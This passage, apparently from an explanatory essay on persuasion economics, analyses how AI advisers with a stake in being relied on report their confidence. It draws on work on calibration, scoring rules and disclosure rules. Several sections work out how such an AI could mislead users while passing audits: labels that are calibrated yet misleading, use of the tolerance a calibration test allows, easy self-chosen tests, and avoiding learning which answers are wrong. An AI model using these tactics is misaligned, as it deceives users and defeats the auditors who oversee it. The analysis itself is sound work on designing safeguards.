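The result depends on the AIs responding to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gets 2 for a just verdict and 1 for an unjust one, and who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Two AIs advise her, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, and their payoffs add up to hers, so the condition holds. If each designs its reports as though it were her only adviser, she averages 5/3 instead of 2, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without any advice.

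Real AIs may also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding one is computationally hard in general, even with a fixed number of senders, states and actions. And the user has to know every AI's reporting rule and draw the right conclusions from all of them.

### Competing to be chosen

In Collina and colleagues' model, an AI's payoff depends on what the user does even if she consults a different AI. Many providers, however, earn money only when the user picks their product. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies senders of this kind, each of which knows only its own quality. The user gains 1 by choosing a good sender, loses 1 by choosing a bad one, and gets 0 if she chooses none.

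Suppose there are two AIs, A and B, each good with probability 0.5 independently of the other, and B reports honestly. If A is also honest, the user chooses A when only A is good and half the time when both are good, for a total of 3/8 of the time. If A always claims to be good, the user chooses A whenever B reports that it is bad, because A then has an even chance of being good and the user breaks the tie in its favour. A is then chosen half the time, so it does better by exaggerating. If the user splits ties between good AIs evenly, honesty by both is an equilibrium only if "both good" is at least twice as likely as "only A good" and at least twice as likely as "only B good". An AI that exaggerates loses to a rival that is certainly good, but this deters it only if such rivals are common.

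The user can remove the incentive to exaggerate by committing to a rule for how she chooses. She chooses A with a probability equal to her belief that only A is good plus half her belief that both are, and treats B the same way. Her beliefs must average to her prior, so A's average chance of being chosen is 3/8 whatever it reports. If both AIs are honest, she gets the highest payoff possible. But A is now indifferent between honesty and exaggeration, so she depends on it being honest without an incentive. She must also stick to the rule even when that means turning down an AI that she would do better to choose.

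A single AI that can infer each user's threshold can tailor its reports so that no user gains from them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the competition result to many users with different goals and finds that personalisation protects users when providers compete. If each provider can commit to a separate reporting rule for each user, a version of the alignment condition guarantees every user nearly the benefit a perfectly aligned AI would give her using the information all providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the same condition allows equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing. A provider that dislikes what some users would do with a piece of information may then withhold it from everyone.

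### Guarding against the worst case

All these results assume that the user knows the AI's reporting rule. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives a decision rule for a user who doesn't. In its model, the AI reports truthfully with a known probability α, and otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The user picks the decision rule with the highest average payoff, assuming that a misaligned AI does whatever harms her most.

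In the running example, the most harmful AI would swap the labels. A user who trusted it would rely on every wrong answer, getting 0, and do the task herself whenever the answer was right, getting 0.8. Her average would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Trusting the AI therefore guarantees her 0.92α + 0.48(1 − α), which exceeds 0.8 only if α is above 8/11, or about 73%. She should follow every report if α is above that threshold and ignore the AI if it is below. Dworczak and Smolin prove that when the user has two actions and no private information, the best rule is almost always all-or-nothing in this way.

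This caution can leave the user worse off if the misaligned AI's only goal is to get her to rely on it. Such an AI calls every answer right, so she does better by trusting the AI once α, the probability that it is truthful, exceeds 62.5%, the same threshold as for partial commitment. A user who is 70% sure that the AI is truthful would average 0.824 by trusting it, but the worst-case rule tells her to do everything herself and get 0.8. The rule suits a user who doesn't know what goal a misaligned AI would have.

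When the user can vary how heavily she relies on an answer, the best rule is more gradual. She sets a *trust region*, a range of reported probabilities around her prior. She accepts any report inside the range as stated and treats any report outside it as if it were at the nearest edge. The rule limits extreme reports because a hostile AI would use them to move her furthest from her prior.

The range of reports that the user should trust can be narrow. Suppose her prior is 50%, a truthful AI's estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and she suffers a squared-error loss if she relies too much or too little. By Dworczak and Smolin's formula, if she is 90% sure that the AI is truthful, she should trust reports between 24% and 76%, and treat a report of 99% as 76%. If she is 80% sure, the range shrinks to between 33% and 67%, and if she is 50% sure or less, she should ignore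 the AI.

With only two possible states, such as a right and a wrong answer, a user can guarantee a gain only if α is above one half. With more states and a wide enough choice of actions, this threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of states, because it is harder for a hostile AI to cancel out everything a truthful one would convey.

The user doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance, at least when the possible reports and her private information are finite. Some strategy for the misaligned AI makes the rule her best response to every report, so she can follow it by acting on her beliefs. She does need an estimate of α. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses a similar weighting of best and worst cases for the earlier decision of how much information to give an AI that may be misaligned.

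Dworczak and Smolin suggest applying their rule in radiology, where a model reports the probability that a growth is malignant. The clinic would use intermediate probabilities as reported and cap the extreme ones. A near-certain report would count as strong evidence, but the doctor would need supporting evidence, such as another test, before treating the diagnosis as settled.

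## Requiring stated confidence to match accuracy

A user can worry less about an AI's hidden reporting rule if its stated percentages are guaranteed to be accurate. The usual standard is *calibration*, which means that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A user can take calibrated percentages at face value, and an outsider can check calibration using only the percentages and whether the answers were right.

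A calibrated AI can still mislead, because calibration only requires each label to match the average accuracy of the answers that carry it, and the AI chooses which answers get which label. In the running example, the AI can mark 75 of every 100 answers "80%" (the 60 right ones and 15 wrong ones) and the other 25, all wrong, "0%". Both labels are calibrated. This is the AI's best rule under commitment, with numbers in place of "high" and "low", so the AI earns 0.75 and the user gets 0.8, no more than she gets without it.

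Requiring stated confidence to match accuracy raises a naive user's payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. A Bayesian user facing an AI that cannot commit gets 0.8 with or without the requirement, but the AI's payoff rises from 0 to 0.75 because the user can now believe its labels.

A calibrated AI can also understate its confidence. In the earlier case, half of the AI's answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and half have a 0.3 chance. Under calibration, the AI gains most by marking "80%" on all of the better answers and a fifth of the worse ones. The user's average payoff is then 0.8, compared with 0.85 under full disclosure.

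### Passing a calibration test

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and a decision-maker who knows neither these nor the forecaster's strategy. In each period, the decision-maker compares the forecaster's past forecasts with what happened. If they match closely enough, he acts on her new forecast as stated; otherwise, she incurs a large penalty for that period. The error he permits shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

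In one of their examples, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, so a truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% can also pass the test if she says 60% on two 80% days for every 20% day, and 40% on the remaining days, in the reverse ratio. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% fails, because it does not always rain when she says it will. The test therefore prevents a forecaster from overstating what she knows, but still allows her to withhold some of it.

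Jain and Perchet prove that this holds generally when the process has stable long-run frequencies. The forecasts that pass the calibration test are those the forecaster can make by merging truthful ones in the right proportions. Her highest long-run payoff is therefore what she would earn in Bayesian persuasion, even though she isn't committed to a reporting rule.

The paper applies this to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state. The true probability is always 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts build the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For suitable weights on these two aims, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best are 15% and 85%. To produce them, it announces 85% on eight-ninths of the days when the truth is 95% and on one-ninth of the days when the truth is 5%.

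Calibration still benefits the user. Jain and Perchet show that a decision-maker who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning that no other fixed response to any given forecast would have served them better on average. In the running example, the user has no regret about relying on "80%" because doing those tasks herself would also have earned her 0.8. But this compares her choices only with others she could have made using the same labels, so it leaves out what she would have gained if the AI had told her which 15 of the 75 answers were wrong.

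Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, either. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the process being forecast can produce calibrated forecasts. In the running example, an AI that marked every answer "60%" would be perfectly calibrated even if it could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

Users might instead learn what each label means from experience. Jain and Perchet consider a decision-maker who responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after that forecast so far. The forecaster can do at least as well against him as under the calibration test, and sometimes better. In their example, she uses two labels consistently for the first half of the game and then swaps them. Because he adjusts slowly, she averages about 2.55 per period instead of 2. Swapping labels would not earn the AI in the running example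 more than 0.75, because a user who saw every result would stop heeding a label once fewer than 80% of the answers carrying it had been right. It could work where users have more than two options.

### What a tolerance costs

A test on a limited number of answers has to allow some error, because even honest labels miss their stated accuracy by chance. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often the AI uses each label:

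calibration error = sum over labels of (share of answers with the label) × |stated confidence − share of them that are right|

Suppose the rule allows an error of 0.03 and the user takes labels at face value. The AI labels a share *m* of its answers "80%", including all the right ones, and labels the rest "0%". The error is then 0.8*m* − 0.6, so the AI can raise *m* to 78.75% without breaking the rule. At that point, only 76% of the answers labeled "80%" are right, and the user's payoff falls to 0.77, less than she would get without the AI.

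| Error allowed | Answers marked "80%" | Share of these that are right | AI's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 78.75% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 87.5% | 69% | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |

Each point of tolerance lowers this user's payoff by one point. At a tolerance of 0.20, the rule no longer restrains the AI. Small distortions are also hard to detect. If answers marked "80%" were right only 76% of the time, an auditor would need to check about 440 of them before the gap amounted to two standard errors.

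The calculation follows an example in *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025). In the paper's model, a forecaster can use any reporting rule whose calibration error stays within a fixed budget, and an agent acts on each forecast as if it were exact. When the forecaster's payoff depends only on what the agent does, some optimal rule divides the probability scale into three ranges. Forecasts in the top range overstate the true chance, those in the bottom range understate it, and those in the middle are exact. Any of the ranges can be empty. The AI in the running example overstates at "80%" and is exact at "0%".

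The forecaster uses its error budget where each point of error gains the most reliance. In the running example, the AI gains 1.25 points of reliance per point of error, which is the slope of the string in the graph used earlier to find its best rule. The AI whose answers have a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance of being right would gain 2 points, because its worse answers are already closer to 80%.

Feng and Tang note that neural networks often make forecasts that are similarly too extreme at both ends of the scale. They suggest that their theorem explains this pattern if we treat the network's training loss as the forecaster's payoff. The resemblance is weak evidence of an incentive to mislead, since honest error can produce the same pattern.

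They also show that a tolerance can benefit the user when she has more than two options. In their example, a third of the cases that favour the forecaster's preferred outcome are certain, and the rest have an 85% chance. The user takes an action the forecaster likes if the forecast is at least 90%. Under perfect calibration, the forecaster has to mix the certain cases with the 85% ones to reach a 90% forecast. With some tolerance, it can call the 85% cases "90%" and report the certain ones as certain, which lets the user take a much more valuable action on those. The user's payoff is 0 with no tolerance, dips to −0.25 at a tolerance of 0.025 and rises to 2.2 at 0.05. Above 0.05, the forecaster reports some doubtful cases as certain, and the user's loss from acting on a false certainty is unlimited. A regulator would have to know a great deal about users' options to aim for such a gain.

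### Calibration for decisions

Full calibration is stricter than a user needs to act on the labels. Suppose an AI marks some answers "80%" and an equal number "90%", and 85% of each group are right. Both labels are wrong, but the user relies on both groups and is right to do so. *Decision calibration* requires only that stated confidence match accuracy on average across the answers that lead a user to the same action.

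*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies this weaker standard to a forecaster who does not know the underlying probabilities. The forecaster has past cases, each with many features and a known outcome, and chooses a prediction model from a given class to influence one or more receivers. In the paper's algorithm, one player adjusts the predictions to raise the forecaster's payoff, while an opposing player looks for the receiver action for which the predictions are most biased and increases the penalty for that bias. The average of their play approaches the best predictor that meets the standard.

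The receivers have almost no regret about acting on these predictions, meaning that none could gain much by replacing one action with another every time the predictions led them to take the first. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to the remaining error. With a single receiver, the forecaster does nearly as well as one who knew all the probabilities and chose from the same class of predictors. The number of past cases the forecaster needs does not depend on how many different situations can arise.

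Tang and colleagues have benign uses in mind, such as a government agency whose climate forecasts guide farmers towards a better mix of crops. But the method works for any goal the forecaster has. A company that trained an AI to maximise reliance, subject to a calibration check, could end up with something like the 80%-and-0% rule from usage data alone, even if nobody designed a misleading label.

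### Fines for miscalibration

A regulator could penalize each unit of error instead of setting a limit. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a sender who reports a probability for each possible state and incurs a penalty equal to λ times its average miscalibration. The penalty could be a fine or damage to the sender's reputation. The receiver is Bayesian and sees the message but not the algorithm behind it. When λ is 0, the messages are cheap talk.

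In the running example, marking one more answer in every 100 as "80%" raises the calibration error by 0.8 points, which lowers the AI's payoff by 0.8λ points. The AI gains one point multiplied by the probability that the user relies on "80%", so it stays calibrated only if that probability is at most 0.8λ. If λ is 0.5, she can rely on "80%" only 40% of the time, and the AI's payoff is 0.3. Once λ reaches 1.25, she can rely on it every time, and the AI gets the full 0.75. In this equilibrium, a heavier penalty makes the AI more credible and raises its payoff, but the user's payoff stays at 0.8 because she is always indifferent between relying on "80%" and not relying on it.

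Guo and Shmaya prove that this pattern holds whenever the sender wants the receiver to buy, provided the measure of miscalibration belongs to a certain family of distances. In the sender's best equilibrium, the sender is calibrated and uses two messages, and its payoff rises with λ until it equals the payoff from commitment. With more than two states, a sender facing a low penalty for miscalibration also chooses messages that are further apart, so that misusing them produces a larger error. They give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who may cancel no more than 1% of bookings. That standard is so strict that a guest whose booking is cancelled, and who hears of another recent cancellation, has good reason to doubt the label.

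Real labels can fall well short of their stated accuracy. The property website Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of having an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes around Chicago in 2018 and found that 53.1% had one in that time. The label may not have deceived anyone, because buyers may know it is inflated and adjust for it. Guo and Shmaya construct an equilibrium in which this happens, and it carries over to the running example. If λ is 1, the AI can mark 75 answers "100%" when only 60 are right, and the user still relies on them, knowing that "100%" means 80%. The AI gains 0.75 and loses 0.15 for its error.

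Some equilibria are better for the user than the one that is best for the AI. If she relies only on answers marked "100%" and λ is above 1, the AI would lose more than it gained from each wrong answer marked "100%". It therefore gives that label only to right answers, and she gets 0.92. Under a strict calibration test, she could similarly accept only labels of 95% or more. The AI would then have to keep almost all wrong answers out of that group, and she would get about 0.89. An interface could do this for her by hiding every label below 95%. But the cut-off has to suit the AI's information. If the AI's best answers have a 0.9 chance of being right, it could not label any answer 95% or more and stay calibrated, and she would be back at 0.8.

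### Scoring each answer

A developer can also reward the AI for the accuracy of its confidence on each answer. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its true belief. One example is the logarithmic score, which is log(*r*) if the answer is right and log(1 − *r*) if it is wrong, where *r* is the stated confidence. An AI that believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right expects a score of −0.673 if it states 60%, −0.693 if it states 50%, and −0.778 if it states 80%.

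Unlike a calibration test, this score penalizes vagueness. The AI that marks 75 answers "80%" and 25 answers "0%" averages −0.38, while an AI that marks every right answer "100%" and every wrong one "0%" gets the maximum of 0.

The incentive can fail when the forecaster also profits from the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. If the true chance of rain is just below the mayor's threshold, the forecaster loses very little of the score by reporting a chance just above it, and gets the kickback.

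The same problem arises at the user's threshold of 0.8. When the AI believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right, saying 80% lowers its expected score by only 0.10 and earns it 1 from her reliance. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the score about ten times the weight of reliance. Even at 100 times the weight, the AI would still say 80% for answers with a chance between 74% and 80%, although the user would lose at most 0.06 on each. If the AI is certain that an answer is wrong, as the running example assumes, saying 80% lowers its expected score by 1.61, so equal weight is enough. Scoring therefore deters overstatement less as an answer's chance of being right approaches the threshold.

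Boutilier proposes subtracting from the score whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision. He proves that every payment rule that makes truthful reporting optimal takes this form. In the running example, the AI would receive a proper score, minus 1 whenever the user relied on the AI.

An expert may refuse such terms if it is free to. To be sure that it takes part, whatever it expects to happen if it refuses, the decision-maker has to guarantee it as much as it would get from its favourite decision. For the AI, this means a payment of 1 for each task the user does herself, which averages 0.4 per answer if the AI reports truthfully. The user gains only 0.12 from full disclosure, so if she has to make the payment herself and both payoffs are in the same units, she loses more than she gains. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker should look for experts who have little stake in the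 decision, whose interests are close to her own, or who can be made to give a forecast. A developer can impose these terms on a model in training.

The subtraction also requires knowing what the expert stands to gain. If the decision-maker knows each of these gains only to within a margin δ, the expert may still have a reason to misreport, but Boutilier shows that it can gain at most 2δ by doing so. He also shows that a suitably designed score limits how far the report strays from the truth. The resulting mistakes occur when the decision-maker is almost indifferent between her options, so they do her little harm. Keeping her threshold secret weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it.

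### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score as a training reward. An 8-billion-parameter language model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers scored each rating against the correct answer and used reinforcement learning to improve the ratings. They treated the answer as fixed during this step, so the model could not raise its score by changing its answer.

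Calibration error on new trivia questions fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The ratings also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half (a measure known as AUROC), rose from 59% before training to 86% after.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 51% to 66%. On common-sense questions, the error did not improve, but AUROC rose from 54% to 64%. Training also reduced the error in four other models, though in two of them it fell only to between 0.13 and 0.15. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results for larger models but have not shown them.

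This is good evidence that training can reduce honest error where a developer can check the answers. It does not show what happens when the model also gains from being relied on, because the score was the only reward for the confidence rating. To preserve the effect in a product, a developer would have to keep user approval out of the reward for stated confidence, much as OpenAI kept the reward for confessions separate from the reward for answers.

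Rewards for abstaining have the same weakness. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −4 for a wrong answer. The model does best to answer only if its chance of being right is at least 80%, which suits the user in the running example. If the model also gains 1 point whenever she relies on its answer, it will answer whenever its chance of being right is above 60%. The developer can restore the 80% cut-off by raising the penalty to 9 points, but has to know both the model's gain and the user's threshold to choose that number.

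Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that a model with a low calibration error can still give uninformative ratings, since one that always gives moderate confidence may look well calibrated. They recommend AUROC as a further check. An AI that marked everything "60%" would be exposed by its AUROC of 50%, but the measure is less help against a strategic AI. The 80%-and-0% rule has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 81%, close to the 86% of the model that researchers trained to be honest. An auditor who saw only these two figures would probably approve both models. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to find out whether the AI knew more than its labels showed, which enforcing a rule of full disclosure would also require.

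## Requiring full disclosure

A rule of full disclosure would give the AI in the running example 0.6 per answer and the user 0.92. Who gains from the rule depends on what would have happened without it.

| Situation without the rule | AI's payoff | User's payoff | AI's change under the rule | User's change under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI commits to its best rule, Bayesian user | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
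| AI cannot commit, Bayesian user | 0 | 0.80 | +0.60 | +0.12 |
| AI calls every answer right, naive user | 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.32 |

If the AI could have committed to partial honesty, the rule moves value from it to the user. Of every 100 answers, the AI has to warn her about 15 wrong ones that it would otherwise have marked "high". It loses 1 on each of them and she gains 0.8. An AI that could not have committed gains even more from the rule than the user does, because she can now believe its reports. A company in that position might welcome regulation. But by the earlier calculation for partial commitment, if the AI followed the rule on fewer than 62.5% of answers and called the rest right whether or not they were, a Bayesian user would ignore its reports and neither side would gain.

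A weaker rule might only require the company to publish the AI's average accuracy. This would change nothing in the running example, because the user already knows that the AI is right 60% of the time, and the average does not show her which answers are wrong.

Telling a user the AI's average accuracy can help if she has misjudged it. If she thought this AI was right 85% of the time, she would rely on every answer and get 0.6. If she knew the true figure, she would get 0.8 again. People make this kind of mistake. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read transcripts of an old television game show and pick which of three contestants was telling the truth. Participants then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the group.

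When the researchers did not disclose the AI's accuracy, participants expected about 60% from all three versions and switched to the AI's guesses at similar rates, between 22% and 25%. Disclosure cut switching to 14% for the worst version and 17% for the middle one, and left it almost unchanged for the best, whose accuracy was what people had expected. It also kept the worst version's advice from making participants less accurate than they were without it. Some people who knew the AI was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guesses, although picking a contestant at random would have been right 33% of the time.

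### Why a rule might be unnecessary

According to a classic argument, sellers will disclose the quality of their products without being forced to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He can leave the box unlabelled, but he cannot put a false number on it.

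A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so, since buyers would pay less for an unlabelled box. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label his box too. The same reasoning applies to 98 and so on down, until an unlabelled box must be empty. Vague labels don't hide the number either. "At least six apples" has to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Economists call this process *unraveling*. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) likewise finds that buyers assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

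Grossman distinguishes a law against lying from a law that requires disclosure. If unraveling works, the law against lying is enough. The AI in the running example already discloses everything when its reports are verifiable and it cannot commit, so a disclosure rule would change nothing in that case.

Many claims about quality are hard to verify, such as Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A warranty can replace such a claim if everyone can see afterwards whether the product failed. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers suspect that the product is likely to fail. Similarly, if an AI provider offered to compensate users for wrong answers marked "high", those labels would be more credible, while a refusal would give users a reason to doubt them.

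### When silence is not read as bad news

Unraveling requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information. *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, shows that when some sellers are uninformed, sellers with good news disclose it and those with bad news stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from uninformed sellers. Buyers therefore lower their estimate of a silent seller's quality, but not to the worst possible level.

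Suppose a user has a threshold of 0.8, and an AI is right 90% of the time but has verifiable evidence about only half of its answers. Of 100 answers, it can prove that 45 are right and knows that 5 are wrong. It has no evidence about the other 50, of which 45 are right. If it proves what it can and says nothing about the rest, the unreported answers are 45 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Each is therefore right with probability 0.82, which is above her threshold, so she relies on it. Her overall payoff is 0.90. A disclosure rule would make the AI reveal the 5 answers it knows are wrong. She would then do those 5 tasks herself, and her payoff would rise to 0.94.

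So the rule helps her more when the AI often has no evidence about its answers, because it then has an excuse for staying silent. If this AI had evidence about more than 56% of its answers, it would lose that excuse, and she would be too suspicious to rely on an answer when it stayed silent.

Unraveling also requires readers to infer that withheld information is unfavourable, and many do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who expected this lack of scepticism withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

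This mistake does the most harm when people have good reason to trust the AI. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, always knows which answers are right, and marks only those. A sceptical user does the unmarked tasks herself and gets 0.98. A user who thinks a missing mark means nothing assumes that unmarked answers have a 90% chance of being right, so she relies on them too and gets 0.90. The same mistake would do her no harm with the less accurate AI of the running example, because she wouldn't rely on an answer with only a 60% chance of being right.

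Markets for ordinary goods show similar gaps. Reviewing earlier research, Erlei and colleagues note that makers of healthier foods disclosed nutritional information voluntarily while makers of less healthy ones often did not, and that mandatory labels then shifted demand. Chatbot users may well be at least as trusting as those shoppers. Most of the answers they read come without a confidence score, so they have little reason to treat a missing score as a warning.

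### Choosing the test

Even if a rule makes the AI report everything it knows, the AI or its developer can still choose what to find out. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor reports every result but gains by choosing which investigation to run.

An AI can do the same if it chooses the check it uses to learn about its answers. Suppose the check passes every right answer and 37.5% of the wrong ones, and the AI shows the user every result. The AI hides nothing it knows, yet its payoff is 0.75 and the user's is 0.8, which is what they would be without the rule. The same arithmetic applies to a company that decides how to evaluate its new models, if buyers think 60% of models are good enough and want to be 80% sure that a given model is. The company could publish every score from an evaluation that all good models and 37.5% of bad ones pass.

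This loophole is harder to close than selective reporting. An auditor with a complete log could catch an AI that ran a check several times and reported only the best result. With this loophole, the log would match the reports exactly, so the auditor would have to ask whether a better check was available and how much effort it would have taken.

A regulator could respond by setting a minimum standard for the check, such as passing at most 10% of wrong answers. The AI in the running example would then choose a check that passed exactly 10%. The user would rely on 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones and get 0.89, while the AI would get 0.64.

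In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a related case in which sellers can also hide their results. A seller who does not know the quality of his asset privately picks a test. The test may yield no verifiable result, so a seller who fails can claim he got none. Buyers learn which test he took only if he discloses the result. Among simple pass/fail tests, he chooses one that is too easy to pass, and a minimum standard makes prices more informative.

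A numerical example illustrates their result. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, buyers pay what they expect the asset to be worth, and half of all tests yield no result. Prices would follow quality most closely with a pass mark of 62. Assets with no disclosed result would then be worth 43 on average. But a seller whose asset is worth 50 would fail this test and get only 43, so the seller gains by secretly switching to an easier test and disclosing the pass. This incentive keeps lowering the pass mark until it reaches 41, which is also the price of an asset with no disclosed result. The seller then has nothing to gain from an easier test.

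DeMarzo and colleagues also find that sellers prefer tests that are more accurate and more likely to yield a result, because such tests make not disclosing a result look worse and a disclosed pass more valuable. Competition for credibility therefore improves the tests in some respects while keeping the pass mark low. Someone judging a developer's evaluation should ask how bad a model could be and still pass, as well as how carefully the developer ran it.

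### The incentive not to know

The extreme choice is to run no test. An AI with 60% accuracy would not choose this, because without any information the user does every task herself. An AI with 90% accuracy earns 1 if it has no information about individual answers, because she relies on all of them, but only 0.9 if it can tell which ones are wrong and has to disclose this. The rule therefore gives it a reason not to test its answers, and the user gets 0.90 instead of 0.98. A developer could fully comply by never building the part of the system that estimates whether each answer is right.

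Economists have studied this incentive since the 1980s. An early paper, *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), covers the case in which testing is free. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) covers firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. The cost differs from firm to firm, and consumers cannot see whether a firm has paid it.

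When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and keep quiet about bad ones. Requiring them to publish bad results too makes testing less attractive, so fewer firms test. If firms knew the same amount under both systems, consumers would be better off with mandatory disclosure. But firms know less under it, and Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society.

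A version of the running example shows how the rule can hurt users. Users' thresholds are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share who rely on an answer equals the probability that it is right. The AIs are right 60% of the time and initially have no information about which answers are right. Each AI can spend resources to check whether an answer is right, and if it is, the AI can then prove it.

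Under mandatory disclosure, an AI that runs the check gets full reliance on 60% of its answers and none on the rest, for an average of 0.6. An AI that skips the check also gets 0.6, because 60% of users rely on an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct. Since the check doesn't increase reliance, no AI runs it, and users' average payoff is 0.68.

If disclosure is voluntary and half of the AIs can run the check easily, those AIs prove their right answers right and stay silent about the wrong ones. The answers without a report are then all those from AIs that did not check and the wrong ones from AIs that did, so an answer without a report is right with probability 0.43. An AI gains 0.34 per answer from being able to check, since it can raise users' belief from 0.43 to 1 on 60% of its answers. Users average 0.71, more than under the mandatory rule, even though the AIs hide every failure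 they find.

This result has two qualifications. First, the AIs' average payoff before costs is still 0.6, so they collectively gain nothing from the money they spend on checks. If their payoffs and the users' are in the same units, the voluntary system is better overall only when a check costs less than about 0.07 per answer. Second, users would average 0.80, more than under either system, if every AI ran the check and disclosed the result.

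That outcome requires a duty to test as well as a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but regulators know too little to do that. Existing rules leave gaps. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

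Stricter enforcement of disclosure does not solve the problem by itself. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that risks a fine if it conceals information. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also discourages the firm from looking for information.

Liability is one way to avoid the problem. Polinsky and Shavell show that if firms compensate consumers for all harm, whether or not the firms were careless, consumers no longer need to know the risks, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result. Firms still have a reason to learn about the risks, because they bear the cost and can set their prices accordingly. Similarly, if a provider paid the user 1 for every wrong answer she relied on, its reliability reports would no longer matter to her. Such compensation may be practical for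 a misfiled expense claim, but it's hard to imagine for a missed tumour.

### How people used disclosed quality

Erlei and colleagues tested disclosure in a simulated market for AI systems. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, they either made the judgement themselves or delegated it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and the rest, which the researchers called lemons, were right 15% of the time. People typically get 50% to 60% right on these tasks. Each correct judgement earned a participant about $0.10.

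Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy labels, which were only partly informative because a third of the lemons also had a high-accuracy label. Each of these six groups had 50 people. A seventh group, of 30 people who all faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

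The accuracy labels led people to choose better systems but not to delegate more. With three lemons in the market, labels raised earnings per task type by 36 coins, out of a maximum of 300. The gain fell to 24 coins with six lemons and to 8 with nine, which was not statistically significant. This decline fits what a Bayesian would learn from the label, since a labelled system was good seven times out of eight with three lemons but only one time in four with nine. In the nine-lemon market, participants should have worked alone but often delegated.

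Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per task type in the market with nine lemons. Participants almost always avoided the lemons but delegated only 57.7% of their judgements. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. If the user in the running example relied on only 57.7% of the answers that the AI truthfully marked "right", she would get 0.87 instead of 0.92, and the AI would earn 0.35 instead of 0.6.

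The experiment measures how users respond to disclosure, not how providers do. The researchers fixed the systems, prices and labels, so no provider could choose an easier test or decline to run one. The labels also gave the average accuracy of each system, not the reliability of single answers. That average was useful because people were choosing among systems of very different quality, but the user in the running example does not have that choice.

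### When less detail helps

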